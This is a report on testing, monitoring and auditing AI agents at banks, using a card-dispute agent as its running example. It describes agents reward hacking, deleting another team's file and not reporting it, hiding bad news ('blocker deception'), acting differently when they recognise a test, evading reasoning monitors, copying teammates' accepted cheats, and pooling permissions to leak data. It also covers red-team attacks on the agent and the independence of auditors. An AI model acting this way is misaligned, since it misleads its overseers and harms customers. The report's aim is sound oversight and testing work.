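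In a validation report, an attack rate can show that a weakness exists, that a repair worked against a known attack, or that one version resists the attack better than another. Estimating how often the agent will fail in use requires runs drawn from the bank's own mix of cases. A careful validator would report the two measures separately. For example, the validator might report no wrongful refunds in 300 disputes picked at random from the last quarter, and then, in another paragraph, that two testers who had ten days and knew the agent's instructions got it to change a phone number in 4 of 20 attempts.

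### How often agents cheat

An agent can also fail by reward hacking, which means meeting the letter of its task in a way its user would reject. Gray Swan's December 2026 figures come from 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
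|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A bank choosing a model could reasonably take the gap between the top and bottom of this table seriously, but smaller gaps are less certain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon may be partly luck. An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model would score 4% if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the others, or if it cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The difference would matter a great deal to a bank whose own use resembled the one bad scenario.

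A good score on one test also does not carry over to another. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models cheated less.

Measured rates also depend heavily on how testers set up the task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had each of the 1,518 runs audited. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs under the ordinary instructions and in 8.5% under the strictest ones, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. Some cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more after a warning, but this could be chance, since each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions.

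Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found far less cheating: one found it in 0.3% of all logs, and another in 3.4% of successful runs. The audits covered different models and used different methods, so their figures can't be used to measure how much cheating has changed. The figures still show that a bank should test an agent under the exact instructions it will be given in use.

Measured rates of cheating are too low when testers miss some cases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to read whole trajectories and flag any action that was outside the task's scope or broke its rules. AISI checked the monitor against cheating that people had found by hand, and treats its results as lower bounds. NIST gives a similar warning about its own review of agent logs. People confirmed each reported case of successful cheating, but the review tool could have missed others.

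### Agents that recognise a test

More runs won't correct the measured failure rate if the agent can recognise tests. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but breaks a rule in 5% of the rest. Testers will measure a failure rate of 1%, while customers will experience 5% if the agent never mistakes their tasks for tests. Ten thousand more runs would make the 1% estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 5%.

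OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests (0.8%), showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the finding from OpenAI's safety report. This doesn't prove that the 0.8% rate is too low, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but a model that has never seen an item might still recognise it as a test from the artificial office setting and a suspiciously tempting shortcut.

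Transformer quotes the evaluator Apollo Research as saying that the earlier GPT-6 Astra recognised evaluations so often that its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment either way. In a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

This problem matters most for tests of behaviour the agent could choose to suppress, such as taking a forbidden shortcut or leaving bad news out of a report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate page on the second, under the name "blocker deception". An agent that misreads a date on a blurred receipt will probably misread it whether or not it suspects a test. Validators can therefore trust a measured error rate more than a measured rate of misconduct.

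Testers can make it harder for an agent to recognise a test by using real work. In the GPT-6 Astra report, OpenAI tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment on its own staff's coding tasks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that there were more than 54,000 tasks and that the model drew roughly half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. A bank could similarly replay last year's card disputes, but the replay would become less faithful as each case went on. Once the agent writes a different letter from the one the bank sent, the merchant's recorded reply no longer fits, and testers have to invent one.

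### Failures among several agents

Tests of a single agent can also mislead a bank that runs hundreds of agents together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that had passed. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

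When agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat moved to a fresh problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These agents were trying to pass automated checks, so the rates may be quite different for agents that settle card disputes. But the experiments give a bank good reason to test agents with the shared notes they will have once deployed, and to delete a blocked cheat from those notes as well as reject it.

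A combination of permissions can be unsafe even if every agent follows its rules. Suppose one agent can read customer files but can't contact anyone outside the bank, while another can write to merchants but can't open the files. If the first can pass notes to the second, together they can send out customer data. Testing each agent's permissions separately wouldn't reveal this.

de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, simulate a subtler failure in lending. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has "thin files", meaning short credit histories that make its members harder to assess. Each of 200 lending components estimates an applicant's creditworthiness and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

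score = estimate − caution × uncertainty

In the simulation, uncertainty is 0.30 for an applicant with an ordinary file and 0.65 for one with a thin file. If both have an estimate of 0.50 and caution is 0.3, they score 0.41 and about 0.31. If caution rises to 1, they score 0.20 and −0.15, so many more cut-offs will separate them.

The local check tests only whether a component treats applicants with the same score alike. All 200 components passed it every time. But they shared a signal about losses on the whole loan book, which made them steadily more cautious, and as it did, the gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 0.05 to 0.41. When the simulation also measured the gap across all components, and restrained the most cautious ones whenever it exceeded 0.05, the gap stayed at 0.052.

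The result depends partly on a weak local check. Each component penalises applicants with thin credit files by itself, so a validator who compared approval rates by group for one component could have found the problem. The shared signal makes the problem worse over time, which a single test before launch would miss. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who work at Santander bank's AI laboratory, present the simulation as a demonstration of the mechanism, not as evidence about real lending. Their remedy relied on perfect information about the gap, which a bank would have to estimate from incomplete data about its applicants.

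### Combining tests with monitoring

A defensible programme uses whole-task tests to estimate a rough failure rate for ordinary cases, and attacks to find weaknesses that ordinary cases would rarely expose. Hsu and colleagues also want a record of which conditions and actions the tests covered, with the gaps marked, and a statement of how closely the test setting matched the real one in its data, tools, permissions and response times. Tests in the bank's own systems match the real setting most closely, but other banks can't easily compare the results with their own.

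Live use can then supply the large numbers that tests can't, provided the bank releases the agent in stages. The dispute agent might go through these:

| Stage | Safeguard | Upper limit on wrongful refunds if none occur |
|---|---|---|
| 300 different past cases | Copy of the bank's systems | 1% |
| 3,000 live cases | Staff approve each refund | 0.1% |
| 30,000 live cases | Automatic refunds up to $50, all checked afterwards | 0.01% |
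| Full use | Automatic refunds up to $500, with continuous monitoring | Depends on how many cases the bank checks |

The limits hold with 95% confidence, under the same assumptions as before. At the second stage, staff should count every wrongful refund the agent proposes, including those they stop. The third stage provides little evidence about disputes over $50, so the bank should start counting again when it raises the cap.

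These limits also assume that the monitor, whether a person or software, notices every failure. If it notices only a share *d* of them, the upper limit after *n* clean cases is about 3/(*d* × *n*). After 3,000 clean cases, the limit is 0.1% if the monitor catches every failure, 0.125% if it catches 80%, and 1% if it catches 10%. The bank can estimate *d* by testing the monitor on trajectories with known failures, including some from the red team's successful attacks.

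*Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which agents overstepped or deceived. None of the agents had effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But the catalogue can include only incidents that somebody discovered, so it would omit any agent that had successfully hidden its actions. OpenAI reported, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, that GPT-6.2 Astra was in some tests better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. For a bank, a monitor that compares the ledger with the case file is safer, because it doesn't rely on the agent's account of itself.

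Monitoring can also warn of trouble before an agent breaks a rule. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues compare the mix of actions a population of agents is taking with the mix the bank expects. In their simulation, this comparison raised the alarm a median of 65 steps before a violation became visible, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only forbidden actions. They built the simulation so that harmless actions changed first, so a bank can't expect the same lead. For the dispute agent, a sudden rise in cases closed without any letter to the merchant would be worth investigating even if every refund looked correct.

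The bank already has to retest after changes to the model, instructions, tools or permissions. It should also retest when monitoring finds a kind of failure that no test had covered, a failure rate in live use above the limit in the validation report, or a lasting shift in the mix of actions the agent takes. Each incident should become a new test, as OpenAI's did. Withholding some of these tests from the people who repair the agent helps, because an agent tuned to pass a particular test may still handle similar cases badly.

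### Evidence that tests predict incidents

None of this shows that agents with better test results cause fewer incidents. To find out, banks would have to record a predicted failure rate for each agent before release, then count the failures and the total number of cases afterwards. *Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026) describes model risk as arising when reported probabilities fail to match realised frequencies, and the same standard can apply to testers' forecasts. If the tests are predictive, then across many agents, those with worse results should have more incidents per thousand cases, and the predicted rates should be roughly right. A test that ranked agents correctly but understated every rate tenfold would help a bank choose between vendors but lead it to underestimate its losses.

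OpenAI has come closest to making such a claim. It found that when a model improved on tests built from real incidents, its behaviour in use also became safer. But OpenAI also added monitoring and gave users more control over the same period, which may explain some of the improvement. Dixon suggests estimating a control's effect by comparing incident counts before and after the bank introduces it. If incidents fall from 100 to 20 a year, the control counts as 80% effective. This works only if the agent handled about the same number of cases, of about the same difficulty, in both years.

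Public incident reports can't yet be used to estimate how often agents fail. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user complaints about agents and labels 121 of them severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and a failure rate would also require the number of tasks that went well, which the collection doesn't include. The collection may still help testers choose what to test. Its classifier labelled 43% of the reports "overeagerness" and only 6% "reward hacking", although the categories overlap and users may not notice when an agent cheats.

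A single bank could check forecasts of common failures fairly quickly. If tests predict one wrongful refund per 1,000 cases and the dispute agent handles 30,000 cases a month, the bank should see about 30 a month, and normally between 20 and 40. A count of 90 would show that the tests had missed something. For a failure that happens once in 50,000 cases, the bank would expect about seven a year. Even if it saw seven, the true rate could be from about three to 14 a year. To test forecasts of failures that rare, banks would have to pool their records, agree on what counts as an incident, and report cases without incidents as well as those with them.

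## How independent testers are, and what access they get

A forecast of how an agent will fail also depends on who ran the tests. The people who attack the card-dispute agent may report to the manager who wants it launched by Friday, or work for a firm that hopes to sell the bank a larger project. They may also have signed a contract that lets the bank keep their findings private. Each of these problems needs its own remedy, so it isn't enough to call the testers independent in a report.

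### Four kinds of independence

Testers are independent of the builders if they did not design the agent and don't report to anyone who did. British and Canadian supervisors expect this much independence from a bank's validators.

Testers have budgetary independence if the people being tested can't decide how much time and money the testers get. If the card department pays for the red team, it can cut a ten-day test to two days without interfering with any findings.

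Testers are independent of the commercial result if they gain nothing when the agent launches. A fixed fee doesn't guarantee this because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor may still expect future work or continued access to depend on the outcome.

Testers also need the freedom to share their findings with outsiders without the company's permission. None of the three grades that Ghanem and Al-Bander give an audit measures this freedom, so an auditor barred from disclosing its findings could still get top marks for independence. For tests of a bank's agent, the right to tell the bank's supervisor may be more useful than the right to tell the public, since a full public report could help thieves.

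| Tester | Independent of the builders? | Of the budget? | Of the commercial result? | Free to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validator | Yes, with a separate reporting line | No, management sets it | Partly, but a bonus may depend on the bank's profits | No, though examiners can ask for the report |
| Consultancy | Yes, unless it helped design the agent | No, the client sets the fee and the scope | Often not, if it wants more work | Rarely, because the client's contract decides |
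| Non-profit evaluator | Yes, though staff may know the builders socially | Largely, if donors pay | Yes, if staff hold no shares in the developer | As far as the access agreement allows |
| Government institute | Yes | Yes, but politicians can cut its funding | Mostly, though a government may want its AI industry to grow | Sometimes, subject to secrecy and the terms of access |

Brundage and colleagues don't consider a company's internal audit function independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself. They are concerned with what outsiders can believe about a developer. A bank that wants to know whether its own agent leaks data has less need to convince outsiders.

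The usual worry about a consultancy is that it depends on its client. Other professions start to question an auditor's independence when one client supplies 10% or 15% of its yearly fees. A firm that charged a developer $450,000 for a basic audit would need $4.5 million in total fees to stay at 10%. Few specialist AI firms may be that large, and there are only a handful of leading developers to audit, so Brundage and colleagues think the limit for AI might have to be higher. They also want auditors to keep auditing separate from consulting, and cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when the lead auditor must sign the findings.

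Non-profits can avoid fees. METR's *Updates* page records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026. But METR still needs developers to give it access. Brundage and colleagues note that developers take part voluntarily and have a lot of influence over the terms, so an evaluator may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose it access to the next model.

A government institute has the same difficulty. The UK's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and receives £66 million a year in public money, so no developer can threaten its income. Yet according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and developers don't have to act on its findings. An institute can therefore be independent in all four ways but know less about the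 released product than the developer's own staff.

### METR's access to Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic described the closest access that any outside evaluator is publicly known to have had. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and also names the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity non-profit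 SecureBio as evaluators.

On 5 November, METR released its first large publication from inside Anthropic, which estimated how fast the company is improving its models and how much of the speed comes from AI doing the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and that METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

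In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Readers can check little of the reasoning behind these estimates, because METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

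For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, which is much broader than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This protects readers, who know that something is missing and roughly what. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have interpreted it differently, and no other expert outside the company can examine it.

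METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR would probably have left out both criticisms if its priority had been to keep its access.

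SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not. The essay quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

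METR has publicly criticised the work of Anthropic's staff despite its friendship with them, which counts against the first complaint. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom supervisors station inside the largest banks, but the law gives those examiners access and a bank can't remove them, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access after an unwelcome report.

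Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving testers access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer can fairly ask how well a tester protects secrets before sharing more of them, but it could also use the question as an excuse to refuse access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records.

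### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers also rely on the employees who answer their questions. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

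OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company denied the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, but did not give its specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

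The researchers give a different account. Korbak says the reason OpenAI gave orally was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang says the stated reason was access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting and Wang had asked the IT department to remove. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a joint letter published on 8 October, the researchers denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They also feared that the company might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

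Without OpenAI's specific reasons, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, employees who aren't sure what they may share will probably share less, and the tester may never learn what they left out. A company could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before a test starts, who may talk to the testers and which records they may hand over. Such conversations can be valuable. METR reported later that month that outside testers with three weeks of deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI has since widened the monitoring's coverage.

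### Who could appoint and pay the tester

In most outside tests today, the company under review chooses the auditor, negotiates the scope and pays the bill. Brundage and colleagues call this the "auditee pays" model and warn that auditors who compete for such contracts can end up rubber-stamping, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Even an honest auditor who wants next year's contract may unconsciously give the client the benefit of the doubt on every close call. Standard contract terms would help a little, because a company could no longer shop around for the auditor that accepts the narrowest scope.

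The company's board could appoint the testers instead. In the United States, the audit committee of a listed company's board already hires the firm that audits its accounts, so the finance director can't dismiss an auditor for asking awkward questions. If the bank's board hired the red team for the card-dispute agent, the card department couldn't dismiss the testers either. But the bank would still be paying them, and the board would have little reason to publish a bad result.

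In Britain, section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the PRA or the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers, require a report on a bank from a "skilled person", often an accountancy or consulting firm. The regulator either approves the bank's choice or appoints someone itself and charges the bank. It decides what the report must cover and receives the findings, so the bank can't withhold them. The Act also requires the bank's suppliers to give the skilled person reasonable help with the matter under review, although this might be hard to enforce against an AI developer in another country.

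The power could suit an agent that handles payments. But regulators tend to use it when they already have a concern, so a skilled person would seldom review the agent before launch. The reports also normally stay confidential, so other banks that use the same model would learn nothing from them.

Brundage and colleagues describe insurers as "natural principals" for audits, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. Two of the paper's co-authors are from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). An insurer could make a red-team test a condition of cover and charge less for an agent that does well, but it would need figures on how often agents fail, and few exist. It would also care only about losses it has to pay. If a policy covered the bank's losses above $250,000 a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to look for a fault that cost $200,000, or for the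 email agent's obstruction of fee waivers. An insurer that excludes AI losses from its policies has no reason to commission any test, so Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly which exclusions to allow.

An insurer's interest in accurate results can also weaken if it sells the certificate. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, describes the company's own standard for AI agents. Accredited outside auditors check the controls, and AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The company discloses a commercial interest in wider use of outside assurance.

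An industry body or regulator could collect a levy into a pooled fund and choose the testers, so that no company picks or directly pays its own auditor. If 500 banks each paid $20,000 a year, the fund would raise $10 million annually. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit offering moderate assurance costs $1 million or more, so the fund could pay for perhaps ten a year. Ten audits could cover the models inside most banks' agents, but not the agents themselves.

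But a fund that relied on a few testers would spread their blind spots to every member. AIUC warns that this kind of concentration can itself create "correlated false confidence". Hiring more firms may not solve the problem if they all use similar AI tools. With *n* reviewers whose mistakes have a correlation of *ρ*, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate the equivalent number of independent reviewers as

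*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

At the correlation of 0.44 implied by the study of AI judges, twenty reviewers provide about as much information as two independent ones. The fund would do better to pay for a few teams that work in different ways, including one that relies mainly on people.

There is little evidence on how well any of these alternatives work, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one. They wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. A pooled fund looks most useful for models that many banks share, because no single bank has the money or the access to examine them. For one bank's agent, giving the regulator the right to choose the tester and receive the report would probably help more than changing who pays.

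### What a bank can't see in a rented model

A bank can give its testers all of the dispute agent's letters, logs and permissions, but it doesn't have the model's weights, an account of how the model was trained or a full history of changes to it. It has to negotiate for access to these. The bank also has to run its own tests of the agent because, as AIUC told the Financial Stability Board, a developer's certificates can't replace them.

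| What the bank can't see | Contract right or disclosure that would help | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | A report, which the bank may read, from an assessor with access to the model's internals | Whether the findings hold with the bank's own tools and letters |
| The training | An account of known weaknesses and of public tests the model may have trained on, plus a promise not to keep or train on the bank's test cases | Methods and data that the developer treats as trade secrets |
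| The change history | Notice before each change, a dated log and time on the old version | Changes the developer thinks too small to report |
| Filters and request routing | The current settings, and notice when they change | How the filters work |
| Failures at other companies | Notice of incidents and near misses that involve the same model | Failures that nobody noticed or reported |

Few banks could do much with a model's weights, so a right to read a specialist's report is more useful to most of them than a right to inspect the weights. When a bank's validators run 300 old disputes through a rented model, those cases pass through the developer's computers. If the developer kept them and trained the next version on them, that version could do well on the same 300 disputes without getting any better at new ones. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise auditors that they won't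 view, keep or train on test material without consent, and a bank could ask for the same promise.

A bank would probably use the right to be told about changes more than any other. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes change a system without giving outside testers a chance to update their assessments, or tell them about the change only afterwards. AIUC would let a bank retest only the parts that a change affects, provided the bank can show that the rest is unaffected, which it can't do without knowing what changed.

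A bank can check some of this without the developer's help. A tool called stampr-AI looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" by querying the model through the same interface customers use. The tool might reveal a change the developer hadn't announced, but the bank would still have to find out whether the change mattered for card disputes.

AIUC also recommends full logs of each run, which would let the bank reconstruct the steps that led to a wrong refund, even if the developer won't say why the model made the mistake.

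A small bank may not get any of these rights from a large developer. It could join other customers in asking for them, or it could run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on computers it controls. An open-weight model run this way would change only when the bank changed it, and an outside tester could examine the weights directly. But the bank might still know little about the training data, which developers of open-weight models don't always release, and it would have to secure and maintain the model itself.

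## Who inside a company should commission the tests

A bank that has negotiated good access to a rented model still has to decide which departments will use that access. If the department that commissions a test doesn't want bad news, it can narrow the scope before anyone attacks the agent. A large bank has at least seven candidates for commissioning tests of its card-dispute agent, which can refund up to $500 without approval.

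### The candidates compared

The entries below are generalisations, and a particular bank may divide these powers differently.

| Candidate | Authority | Skills | Conflict of interest | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner (card operations) | Controls the agent's budget and launch date | Knows how disputes work and what customers complain about | Gains from an early launch | Faults that look like savings, such as customers who give up |
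| Model risk | Can refuse approval, if the bank's policy covers agents | Independent review, statistics | May have approved an earlier version | Attacks, and harm unrelated to accuracy |
| Information security | Can cut off the agent's access within minutes | Attacks, incident response | Often set up the permissions under test | Unfair treatment with no intruder involved |
| Compliance | Can usually stop conduct that breaks the law | Consumer rules, complaints | May have approved the policy the agent follows | Technical weaknesses, and harm that is legal |
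| Internal audit | Can see any record and report to the board, but only recommends changes | Evidence, controls, follow-up | Would later have to assess its own tests | Whatever changes between audits |
| Central AI office | Often only advisory | Knows the models and sees agents across the whole bank | Often judged by how widely staff use AI | Details of each business, and flaws in the platform it chose |
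| Board's risk committee | Can overrule any manager | Weighing risks across the bank, but rarely technical | Depends on managers for information | Problems that nobody reports to it |

### Who bears the cost of delay and failure

The card department shouldn't decide how much testing its agent gets, even though it knows more about disputes than anyone else in the bank. Suppose the agent will save the department $40,000 a week, and a thorough test would delay the launch by three weeks, at a cost of $120,000. Without the test, there is a 10% chance that a flaw it would have caught costs the bank $2 million, an expected loss of $200,000. The bank should therefore run the test. But if the bank's accounts charge only a quarter of such losses to the card department, the department expects to lose $50,000 by skipping the test and $120,000 by running it, so an honest manager who looks only at the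 department's figures would skip it.

Validators have the opposite incentive, because they receive none of the savings from an agent they approve and much of the blame if it goes wrong. According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), which covers discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025, participants said that cautious second-line risk teams may be delaying AI projects, but disagreed about whether the caution was excessive. They attributed it partly to a shortage of AI skills and partly to a wish to be able to prove compliance. The Bank named no speakers, so readers can't tell how many came from departments whose projects the risk teams had delayed.

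In a bank with a model risk department, the head of that department is the best person to commission tests by default, because too much caution is easier to correct than too little. A card manager will complain if a test seems too long, but nobody will complain if a test is never run. The bank should set a deadline for each test and let the card department appeal to the chief risk officer.

Information security has the strongest competing claim to commission the tests, because its staff know how to attack an agent and can shut it down. But they may also have given the agent its permissions, in which case a leaked customer file could be partly their own mistake. They are well placed to run the attacks but shouldn't decide alone what to test. A central AI office can keep the inventory of agents and supply test environments. But if the bank judges that office by how many employees use AI, every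 failed test counts against the office.

Any second-line team may struggle to find staff for the tests. *ERM's influence is growing as its ranks are shrinking* (Santos, 2026) reports that enterprise risk teams, which oversee risk across a whole company, are taking on responsibility for AI while most have flat or falling headcount. A head of model risk who can test only a few agents properly will have to choose them by materiality and hire outsiders for some of the work.

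### Why internal audit should assess the programme

Internal audit should normally assess the testing programme instead of commissioning or running the tests, even though it already reports to the board and has no agents of its own to launch. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC likewise write that internal audit "would generally not duplicate" work such as validation. That guidance excludes agents, but the reason for separating the two roles applies to them too.

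A test that an agent must pass before launch is a control, like a second signature on a large payment. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supplemental Policy Statement on the Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing* (2013), internal auditors at institutions with more than $10 billion in assets should not design or operate the institution's controls. If auditors ran the red-team test and missed the trick of splitting a $1,200 refund into three payments of $400, they would have to investigate why their own test failed.

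Auditors can check a lot without running the tests themselves. They could pick 20 agents from the inventory and check that each one runs the version the testers examined, that the scope of the tests matched the agent's permissions, and that someone fixed the problems the testers found. They could rerun a few attacks to see whether they get the same results. They could also compare the inventory with the list of accounts that can reach customer data, which might reveal agents nobody registered.

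The Federal Reserve gives internal auditors considerable authority for this work. It says their charter should let them see any relevant record and examine any activity. The head of audit should report to the board's audit committee on audit matters, including the head's own pay and performance. If a department's controls are inadequate, auditors may recommend restricting its business until the controls work. For the dispute agent, that could mean suspending automatic refunds. Auditors recruited from elsewhere in the bank should wait a year before auditing their former work, so a validator who moved to internal audit couldn't immediately assess the red-team programme.

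*AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 77% of audit departments include AI assessments in their audit plans. But an assessment could be as little as a review of the company's AI policy, so the figure doesn't show that auditors are examining how anyone tests agents.

The separation has exceptions. If an agent causes serious harm after passing its tests, and the board suspects that the model risk team ignored a warning, internal audit could hire specialists to repeat the tests. The auditors would be investigating one failure and wouldn't be approving future launches.

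### Internal audit at AI developers

The companies that build the most capable models face the same question with less to build on, because many of them are young and grew quickly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out four choices for them. One reason to make them now is that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage systemic risk, and must report the results to their board or its equivalent.

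A developer has to choose whether its auditors examine the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or governance, meaning who decides on a release and who can stop one. An audit of the model gives the most direct evidence of dangerous behaviour, but it costs the most, can delay a release and goes out of date fastest. An audit of governance is cheap and stays valid longer, but it can miss what happens in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had written policies on risks and incidents before its 2017 breach but left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

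The developer also chooses who audits it. Employees know the company and can study its secrets without sharing them with another firm, but outsiders may doubt the employees' conclusions. An outside firm looks more independent, though it needs access to sensitive data and may also want to sell the developer consulting. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who brings in specialists for particular reviews. The arrangement can change as a company grows. The British bank Monzo, for example, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and did most of it in-house by 2024.

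Companies also have to choose how often to audit. Other industries typically review high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days, which means about three releases between yearly audits. They suggest keeping the yearly review for governance and stable systems, and auditing the riskiest areas more often. When something unexpected happens, a rapid review lasting six to eight weeks can provide limited assurance. Automated checks can run continuously, but someone has to audit them too.

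The last choice is what the auditors may see, from organisation charts and written procedures to staff interviews, incident records and the model itself. An auditor who sees only the procedures can judge whether a control is well designed, but not whether it works. If a developer won't give auditors technical access even under close supervision, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to say that their assurance is limited.

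Gomez and colleagues draw on auditing standards and the experience of other industries, and they have no results from an AI developer that has tried their scheme. Their paper still suggests how a bank could divide its own audit work. The bank's auditors could examine access controls and release decisions themselves and hire specialists to check a sample of the red-team tests. Auditors who read only the release committee's minutes would not learn that the refund limit applied to each payment instead of each case.

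### Supervisors' reliance on internal auditors

US supervisors have recently begun to rely more on internal auditors. Since October 2025, the Federal Reserve has told its examiners not to repeat a bank's own check that it has fixed a problem, unless they have rated the bank's internal audit unsatisfactory. *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reported risk managers' warnings that the United States was substituting auditors for supervisors, which could compromise the auditors' independence. If an auditor's signature can close a matter requiring attention, every manager who wants it closed has a reason to press the auditor. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025) called the change a shift "from oversight to reliance" and expected tension when auditors and supervisors reach different conclusions.

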